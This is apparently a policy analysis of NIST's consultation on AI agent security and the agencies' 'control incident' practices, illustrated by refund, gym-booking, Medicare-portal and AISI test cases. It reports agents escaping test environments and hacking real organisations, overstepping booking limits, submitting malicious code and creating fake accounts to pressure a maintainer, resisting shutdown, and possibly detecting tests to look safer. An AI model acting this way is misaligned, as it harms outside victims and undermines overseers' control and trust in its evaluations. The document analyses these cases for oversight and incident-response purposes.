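The sharpest criticism came from a small group, The Box Commons. Its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) calls NIST's security framing "dangerously incomplete", arguing that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour. The group wants NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a distinct domain, and cites court rulings, insurance exclusions and state laws in support.

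In *Docket NIST-2025-0035*, Taylor (2026) asks for a "behavioral trust layer" to determine whether an agent is fit to carry out transactions. Taylor distinguishes this from authentication (is it the right agent?) and authorisation (is it allowed to act?). The distinction fits the overgenerous refund well, because that agent has a valid key and permission to pay but still shouldn't be handling refunds.

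Both have an interest in the outcome. The Box Commons is building a credential system for agents, and Taylor founded TrustMyBot, which develops certification for them. This is a reason to be careful about the proposed solution, though their account of the problem may still be right.

Okta, which sells identity software, wanted NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities", and other companies promoted their own identity systems. Wallsten and Oh Lam worry that whichever design NIST adopts will give its owner a lasting advantage, though they think the market is currently too fragmented for any one company to dictate the whole framework.

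Academics and civil society groups had less of a commercial stake. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), written for the Computing Community Consortium, an academic computing body, describes securing agents as in many ways "fundamentally different" from earlier cybersecurity challenges. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* draws on real incidents and on legal and institutional ways of keeping agents under human control, and cites research on models that resist being shut down.

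According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers looking for ways to evaluate reliability argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. A refund agent that handled 1,000 requests a day would make about one mistake a day at the lower rate and one every 100 days at the higher rate. To be 95% confident that an agent meets these rates, a tester would need to run about 3,000 representative requests without a failure for the lower rate and about 300,000 for the higher. Typical security audits don't include tests on that scale.

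### Does security presume an adversary?

Much security writing does assume an enemy. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US think tank FDD, compares the hijacking of agents to "reflexive control", a Cold War technique of tricking a target into harming itself while it believes it is acting in its own interest. This describes the injected refund well but doesn't apply to the overgenerous one.

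Defenders of reuse can reply that the security field is already changing. The Five Eyes agencies list specification gaming as a risk, and it also appears in NIST's request. The most convincing example is the control incident, which by definition no attacker instructed. NIST, NSA and CISA define it in guidance that builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, so an existing framework can evidently cover such a failure.

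The overgenerous refund could qualify as a control incident. The definition covers policies, written or unwritten, that an operator imposes to set the intended scope of a task, and a refund policy is arguably one. A single late refund would hardly be "significant", as the definition requires, but weeks of them might be. However, the practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Deployers such as the retailer are only a possible further audience.

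According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft told NIST that federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. NIST still asks in its request about specification gaming only where it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. The reply therefore shows that security doesn't have to presume an adversary, but it is more doubtful whether a security team will look for harm that leaves all three properties intact.

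### Can a passed audit displace harder questions?

Critics also worry that once an agent has passed an audit, nobody will ask whether the company should be using it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that an organisation can follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework completely and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. The paper proposes formal permission to deploy a particular system in a particular setting, which it compares to the airworthiness certificates that aviation regulators issue.

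TechNet also cited aviation, but as a model of flexible standards that specify results and leave the design to manufacturers. Both descriptions are accurate, because aviation regulators often let manufacturers choose how to meet a requirement but must still approve an airliner before it can carry passengers. Companies that want similarly flexible rules for their agents should expect to be asked whether those agents should need approval too.

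The worry about audits is more serious because voluntary standards often become compulsory in practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and procurement rules and insurers to adopt it too. A retailer would then have a strong reason to meet the standard and much less reason to look into anything outside it, such as whether its satisfaction target is a good idea.

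One reply is that a new regime would have the same problem. A certificate of "behavioral trust" could discourage further questions as much as an ISO certificate does, and perhaps more, because its name suggests a broader guarantee. Studies of conventional compliance have found serious weaknesses in the standards but have not settled whether audits make companies more secure overall. The objection therefore supports limiting what certificates claim more than it supports creating a new framework. For example, a retailer could have its auditor list the questions the audit did not address, including those about the refund policy and the satisfaction target.

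### Would a separate regime be slow and duplicate work?

Supporters of reuse say that it would, and some history supports them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which argued for reuse before most companies had agents, describes how NIST produced its AI Risk Management Framework. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST spent 18 months drafting and consulting before publishing the first complete version in January 2023. The framework was voluntary, and NIST did not have to design certificates, inspections or penalties for it.

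A separate regime would also make companies repeat much of what they already do. The retailer would have to show its spending cap, access list and logs to another assessor, probably in a different format. Small companies would suffer most. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the App Association, a trade group for small developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut its members out.

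But reuse has not been quick either. NIST announced its overlay for agents more than a year ago and still has not released a public draft. Existing frameworks save time where a safeguard already exists and only needs a new example, as with least privilege. They save much less where nobody yet knows how to test for a problem. For example, researchers will need just as long to work out how to measure an agent's tendency to game its targets, whichever framework eventually includes the result.

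The choice is also less stark than the argument about speed implies, because The Box Commons calls for a new domain within security and Taylor calls for a layer on top of authentication and authorisation. NIST could add a small set of behavioural tests to its existing catalogue, and the retailer's assessor would then do one audit with an extra section. That would avoid most of the duplication, though assessors would still need to know how to test behaviour.

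### Studies that count what frameworks miss

A few researchers have tried to measure the gaps. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) adapted the line-by-line method that Stevens and colleagues had used on conventional compliance standards. Five researchers read three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded every recommendation that could compromise security if someone followed it as written, and discarded those they couldn't agree on. Four industry experts then validated the findings.

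The researchers found 136 concerns, such as vague instructions and unenforceable requirements. They scored each one by multiplying its probability (1 to 5) by its severity (1 to 4). By their measures, NIST's framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the UK toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

These percentages are less precise than they look. They describe the problems the researchers found in each document, so they can't show what share of all AI risks a framework misses. The scores also rest on judgement. Under the formula, a frequent but negligible problem gets 5 points and an unlikely catastrophe gets 4, a ranking few security managers would accept. The researchers agreed closely with one another, with a score of at least 0.84 for each document on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't show that the problems would cause harm in practice.

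Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the UK and EU documents were meant to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI. They criticise organisations for relying on such frameworks as security guides, and don't say that the frameworks fail at their original purpose. The study found that general AI frameworks are weak on security, which is a reason to use them together with something like SP 800-53, although people sometimes cite numbers like these as evidence against reusing security frameworks. The researchers did not examine whether security catalogues miss bad behaviour by agents, which is the gap that matters for the overgenerous refund.

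*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), submitted to NIST in response to its request, compares 16 security and governance frameworks with a list of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. To build the list, the researchers started from a long technical description of such systems and had generative AI propose about 1,700 possible threats. An expert with a professional certification in agents then reviewed the proposals, and the researchers sorted the results into nine categories.

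The retailer could check for two of the more practical threats in an afternoon. If the system approves requests automatically after two hours without an answer, an attacker could submit a dangerous request on a Friday evening. An approval button labelled "Update customer record" could also conceal a direct change to a company's main database.

The paper scored each framework's treatment of each threat on a three-point scale, with an average of 2 as the expected minimum. The frameworks did worst on non-determinism, meaning that agents tend to act differently in similar situations, with an average of 1.231. OWASP's project on agent security did best overall, with 65.3% coverage, yet no framework covered a majority of any category. These last two results seem to conflict, but they would be consistent if coverage is the average score divided by three, because 65.3% would then mean an average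 of 1.96, just under the minimum. On that reading, a framework that ignored every threat would average 1 and still have 33% coverage.

The selection of threats is a bigger problem. Nguyen and colleagues told the AI to propose only threats that differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in several NIST publications. This kept the list focused on what is new about groups of agents, but it also removed many of the threats that existing frameworks were most likely to cover. Low scores were therefore almost guaranteed, at least for NIST's own frameworks. The list is useful for finding gaps, but the scores are weak evidence of how much of an agent's total risk the frameworks address.

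In a fairer test, independent assessors would examine real failures at companies using agents, whether or not an attacker was involved, and judge which safeguards in each framework would have prevented them. They would also need to record the harms that each framework did prevent, which are much harder to find because they rarely make the news.

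## Agent incidents that involve no attacker

In 2026 the public learned of many cases in which an agent broke into a system although nobody had attacked the agent. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at the leading AI companies thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened.

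On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for managing control incidents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices apply especially to models not yet in use and to models with reduced safeguards.

### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, an agent compromises policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or to keep humans in charge. The incident can happen while a company is developing, testing or using the agent, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

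The agent's actions must also be "uninstructed", and an attacker's instructions count as well as the operator's. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is therefore acting on instructions, and so is an agent whose model somebody has deliberately backdoored (built to misbehave on a secret signal). The agencies don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident, even though the retailer never told its agent to pay an attacker $10,000. The word is meant to separate what an agent does on somebody's orders from what it does on its own, and security teams already have procedures for attackers.

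Blame will be harder to assign when an attacker is only partly responsible for an incident. Suppose an attacker's message asks an agent for a customer's address, the gateway refuses the request, and the agent finds its own way around the gateway. The attacker supplied only the goal. An investigator would need a log of both the message and the agent's later steps to decide how much of the incident to blame on the attacker and how much on the agent.

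Implicit policies are the hardest part of the definition to audit. An assessor can check a written rule against the log, but has to ask the operator about an unwritten one, usually after something has gone wrong. Leaving implicit policies out of the definition would be worse, because it could miss cases like Microsoft's example of an agent that deletes old records to free up storage, which the owner may never have thought to forbid.

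The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the refund agent tries to refund goods that were never returned and the gateway blocks the payment, that is probably a near-miss. The retailer will find out only if the gateway logs blocked payments as well as successful ones.

### Source and target

The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, which can be any system or information. A single event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers without anyone telling it to.

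In the May slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) wrote that NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, is for cybersecurity incidents and that an AI system fits its working definition as a victim or target. An agent that itself causes the problem needed another category.

The agencies write that the two types of incident are "not coextensive". They give four examples of control incidents outside computer security, in which agents:

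- move physical machinery in unauthorised ways
- contact outsiders without permission
- exploit a weakness or misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake
- make unauthorised financial transactions

The agencies also quote the US statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which is broad enough to weaken some of these examples. It includes violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies (an organisation's rules on what people may do with its systems), as well as threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

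An agent that exploits a misconfiguration will usually break a security policy, and may well also endanger the integrity of a system. An agent that has compromised any security measure has very likely violated a security policy. Many companies' acceptable use policies would forbid unauthorised messages to outsiders, and some unauthorised payments are illegal.

Business rules, such as a refund policy, and unwritten expectations make up most of what the statute does not cover. Acceptable use policies are normally written for people, so it is unclear whether software can violate one. A company could remove that doubt by stating that its policy covers agents and naming an employee responsible for each agent.

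The overlap is therefore only partial, as the agencies claim, but it is larger than their examples suggest. Its size depends on how each company words its policies. Two retailers could have the same failure, and only the one with a broad acceptable use policy would have to call it a cybersecurity incident. Incident counts may therefore not be comparable between companies.

A simpler approach is to sort incidents by cause. Slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, show a division from its 2021 white paper between intentional failures, such as data poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. This division doesn't depend on how a company words its policies. But the unintentional group includes both a clerk who types the wrong number and an agent that learns to ignore its refund policy, and those problems need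 different fixes.

### The two refunds

The injected refund is a cybersecurity incident because the attacker obtains access keys and a false payment. It is not primarily a control incident, since the attacker directed the agent to provide both.

The overgenerous refunds are a control incident once the losses become significant. The agencies' mention of unauthorised financial transactions supports this. The retailer could object that the gateway authorised every payment, but the refunds broke the retailer's written policy.

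The agencies ask whether the operator directed the agent to take the action. The retailer might also argue that it did so by setting a satisfaction target, but it never told the agent to refund goods that customers had kept. Nor do the customers' requests for their money back make the refunds instructed actions, because an honest customer is neither the operator nor an adversary.

A customer who lies about a damaged parcel is arguably an adversarial source. If so, her refund counts as instructed, and the retailer has a case of fraud. Two identical refunds could then fall into different categories because only one of the customers was honest, and the retailer might never know which one. In some versions of the story from IBM, a customer talked the agent into the first improper refund and the agent then kept issuing them by itself, so the control incident would begin with those later refunds.

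The overgenerous refund is also a cybersecurity incident if the retailer's acceptable use policy includes its refund rules.

The agencies leave each organisation to define "significant", and advise setting criteria and severity scores in advance. The retailer could open an incident when refunds against policy reach $1,000 in a week, which would take seven refunds at $149 each. Without a threshold like this, a manager who likes the rising satisfaction scores could decide each week that the losses were still too small to matter.

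### The ten practices and the Cybersecurity Framework

The practices follow five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart |
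| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

The agencies built these on existing guidance, which the White House also asked for. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the federal AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI incident response to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices".

Many steps cite an entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Each entry's code begins with an abbreviation of its function, such as PR for Protect, ID for Identify or RS for Respond. These are the references for all the steps in practice 1 and the first three in practice 2.

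| Step | Framework reference |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Limit the agent's access to what its task needs | PR.AA-05 |
| 1.2 Use single-use infrastructure and limit communication between agents | PR.IR-01 |
| 1.3 Tell the agent the scope and limits of its task | None |
| 1.4 Find and restrict ways for an agent to persist or communicate without permission | ID.RA-05, PR.IR-01 |
| 1.5 Restrict network access, with a list of approved destinations where possible | PR.IR-01 |
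| 1.6 Write a policy with planned responses and automate its enforcement | None, but cites SP 800-61 |
| 1.7 Build ways to stop an agent quickly | RS.MI-01 |
| 1.8 Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently | ID.RA-05, ID.RA-06 |
| 1.9 Test the safeguards with red teams before relying on them | ID.IM-02 |
| 1.10 Follow good engineering practice | PR.DS-01, PR.PS-06 |
| 2.1 Set criteria and severity scores for incidents | ID.RA-06, RS.MA-03 |
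| 2.2 Run drills | ID.IM-02 |
| 2.3 Give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents | None, but cites SP 800-61 |

Ten of these 13 steps cite the framework. Two others cite SP 800-61, whose latest revision NIST built on the same framework. Only step 1.3, telling the agent the limits of its task, has no reference.

The pattern suggests that much of the preparation for a control incident is ordinary security work. A retailer that already limits access, restricts network connections and rehearses its response can reuse much of that work. Step 1.3 is different because it depends on the agent understanding and following an instruction. An assessor can confirm that the system prompt contains the limits, but the agent in the overgenerous refund case also had a written policy, so the presence of limits doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow them.

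The agencies don't explain the missing reference, which may also be an accident of drafting. The framework has entries on training staff to work securely, and the agencies could have cited one of those if they were willing to treat the agent as a member of staff.

The existing references don't show that the framework is sufficient. ID.RA-05 and ID.RA-06 concern understanding risks and choosing responses to them. A company could do both competently without considering that its own software might search for weaknesses, which is the point of step 1.8. Similarly, PR.IR-01 concerns protecting networks from unauthorised access and use, but two agents that coordinate in secret may both be authorised to use the network. In both cases the agencies have added something new to an old entry, so a firm that had already marked the entry as complete would need to review it.

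Counting references also treats every step as equally important. Restricting an agent's network access could prevent an escape, while a severity score only helps after one has happened.

### Monitors, shutdowns and auditors

Some of the later advice has less precedent in conventional security. Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this, because their tests produce too much data for people to read.

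Both can be right, since a person can't read everything but can check whether the monitor works. The retailer could plant 20 policy-breaking refunds in a test copy of the system and count how many the monitor flags. Some should look ordinary apart from the missing return, because a monitor built on the same model as the agent might accept the same excuses.

The agencies also want companies to have policies for when to shut down a model or a test, and want senior executives to be briefed on the risks before taking part in decisions to pause or restart. An assessor can check for a record of the decision, who made it and what they knew. For the retailer, such a record would be most useful at the restart. Switching the refund agent off stops the overgenerous refunds, but they will probably resume if a manager switches it back on with the same satisfaction target and limits.

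The practices also recommend independent outside auditors. According to Johnson, critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. A security firm is probably better at finding out how an agent left its test environment, but it may have no method for finding out why the agent tried to leave, which is closer to what METR studies. A serious control incident is likely to need both kinds of expertise.

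### The gym-booking agent

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded the next day and identified the behaviour as specification gaming, a risk it had already described in the Five Eyes guidance.

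The US definitions have no legal force in Australia, but they are useful for classifying the event. Under them, the gym had a cybersecurity incident because someone else's software changed its records without authority and damaged their integrity. The definitions don't require a data leak or intent to harm.

The incident was less clearly a control incident. The definition covers policies imposed by the agent's operator, but the agent broke the gym's rule. The operator is either the user or the company that provides the assistant. If either had even an implicit rule against tampering with other people's bookings, as most people would assume, the agent compromised it. However, a place on a gym waiting list may not be "significant" enough to qualify. The incident is probably best described as a cybersecurity incident for the gym and a very minor control incident for the operator.

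The most relevant security controls were on the gym's side. A booking system should check that each customer has permission for each change, whether the request comes from a person or an agent. ASD advises organisations with online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication, and to consider that agents may find weaknesses quickly and at scale. A small gym can no longer count on customers not bothering to look for flaws in its website, because the agents they send will try whatever gets them into the class.

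ASD tells individuals to keep a human in the loop, particularly when an agent deals with third-party services or may affect other users. Human approval would have helped if the assistant had shown its user what it was about to change. A user asked only to approve "booking Thursday's class" would not have learned that another customer would lose her place.

ASD's notice does not mention a duty to report the incident. Under Australia's privacy law, organisations generally have to notify people of a data breach only when it is likely to cause serious harm, and this one was very unlikely to. Out of fairness, the user or the provider should have told the gym, which could then have put the other customer back on the list.

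### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Unauthorised entry to a government data portal is a cybersecurity incident under the statutory definition, even if the intruder does little inside. This entry was also a control incident if, as seems to be the case, nobody directed the agent to enter the portal. It is the clearest of the three events, with an AI system as the source and a government system as the target.

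Of the security controls relevant to the breach, the government was responsible for the portal's access checks, and OpenAI was responsible for limiting where its agent could go. For OpenAI's part, the agencies' advice on network access is the most relevant. An agent that can connect only to a short list of approved addresses can't reach a health portal unless somebody has put the portal on the list, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Such a list is less practical for an agent whose job is to search the open web, so its operator has to depend more on monitoring.

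The prime minister's remarks also show a problem with severity scores based only on damage. Such a score would rank this incident low, perhaps too low for a company to tell anyone, yet the Australian government clearly cared about more than the damage. A company setting its own criteria should probably give extra weight to any entry into an outsider's system, even if nothing is missing afterwards.

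The practices didn't exist in June, but if OpenAI had followed them, it would have contacted the Australian government as an affected party under practice 8, separately from any notice to government under practice 9. The distinction matters when the victim is abroad, because a US company could report promptly to a US agency and still leave the foreign owner of the system uninformed for months.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

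In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute describes what it learned in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted.

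The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Testers can have good reason to turn off such safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. But containment then depends more on the test environment, which an open internet connection weakens. Three months later, the agencies wrote their practices for tests like this one, of a capable model with reduced safeguards.

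In a cyber test, the operator often wants the model to attack something, so whether an attack was "uninstructed" depends on whether the operator wanted the model to attack that particular target. An outside volunteer's project was presumably not part of the intended task, which makes the event a control incident even if the operator expected some hacking.

It was probably a cybersecurity incident too, although anyone may offer code to a typical open project and the maintainer is free to refuse it. The statutory definition includes imminent danger to a project's integrity, and malicious code poses that danger if there is a real chance that the maintainer will accept it. The definition also covers violations of acceptable use policies, and fake accounts would violate the policies of most websites that host software, whether or not the code was ever accepted.

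When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is evidence about step 1.3 in the agencies' practices, the one without a framework reference. Operators shouldn't expect a model to infer the limits of its task from the facts, even when it can explain why exceeding them would be wrong. The result doesn't show that instructions are useless, because the model was given a fact about the target rather than an order to leave it alone.

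Restricting network access would have protected the maintainer without relying on the model's judgement, but it would also have made the test less realistic.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often described the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the test, and it is hard to know how much. An assessor who saw only the lower attack rate would be too optimistic about how the same model would behave in real use.

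Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A standard security report has no field for this kind of judgement about a model's behaviour. It would list the accounts, the code and the open connection, and a reader could conclude that closing the connection had solved the problem.

The maintainer and the website hosting the project had the most urgent need to know, because they had to find and remove the code and the accounts. Anthropic also needed to know, since other customers were using its models. Practice 9, notifying government, fits this case oddly because the operator was already part of a government.

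### Who has to report an agent's incident

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which companies tend to conflate. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge between developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying incident. A blog post by an AI company may be useful information sharing, but it doesn't notify a particular authority by a particular date.

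The October practices recommend notifying government but don't require it. Conventional reporting laws are mandatory, but many place the duty on the victim. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 US law, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents they suffer. Poireault (2026) wrote in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* in late September that the rules were expected to move forward soon but that key details were still uncertain.

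Making the victim report an incident makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who won't report himself. It works badly for a control incident, because the company running the agent can be identified, has the logs, and may know about a break-in long before the victim does. Australia could not have reported the Medicare breach in July, or done anything about it, because it didn't know. A reporting rule for agents should therefore apply to the company running the agent as well as the victim. The EU's AI Act already does something like this for the most capable models, and the Commission has said that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an escape in May.

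Neither kind of rule covers the overgenerous refund very well. The retailer both runs the agent and loses the money, and a national authority has no interest in a few thousand dollars of refunds. The software company that sold the agent would want to know, since other shops may have set similar targets. The model's maker might want to know too. Each sees only part of the problem. The retailer can see the payments and the software company may hold the agent's logs, but only the model's maker could notice the same behavior in agents sold by different companies.

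NIST says it still needs to clarify how developers, deployers and users should coordinate and what each is responsible for, along with monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. Until it does, the retailer could put a reporting clause in its contract with the software company. The clause should cover breaches of the retailer's policies as well as security incidents. Otherwise, the software company could reasonably say that a policy breach wasn't reportable.

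### Outside victims

An opinion piece published on December 3, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), criticises the practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The three events partly support this complaint. The gym, the Australian government and the software maintainer had no say in how the agent was set up. They couldn't have followed most of the practices, which are about containing, monitoring and shutting down an agent, because the agent belonged to somebody else.

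The practices contain a partial answer. Step 2.3 is for organisations to create a channel where affected outsiders can report incidents and provide information, and practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties. Better containment also protects outsiders, who benefit most if the agent never gets out. Victims of an agent can also use much of the ordinary guidance for victims of hackers, such as replacing stolen passwords and restoring altered records.

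But a victim of an agent also has questions that the ordinary guidance doesn't cover. A software project's maintainer, for example, would want to know whether an AI system wrote the suspicious code, who was running it, whether it had stopped, and whether it had created other accounts. Only the operator can answer most of these questions, and its lawyers may not want it to. A reporting channel is of little use to a victim who doesn't know which company to contact or that anything has happened.

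The agencies could recommend a deadline for telling affected parties and a minimum list of what to tell them. EU law already gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning about an actively exploited vulnerability. A similar deadline for control incidents could start when the operator learns that its agent has entered someone else's system. The first message could give only the time of entry, the system affected, whether the agent is still running and whom to call.
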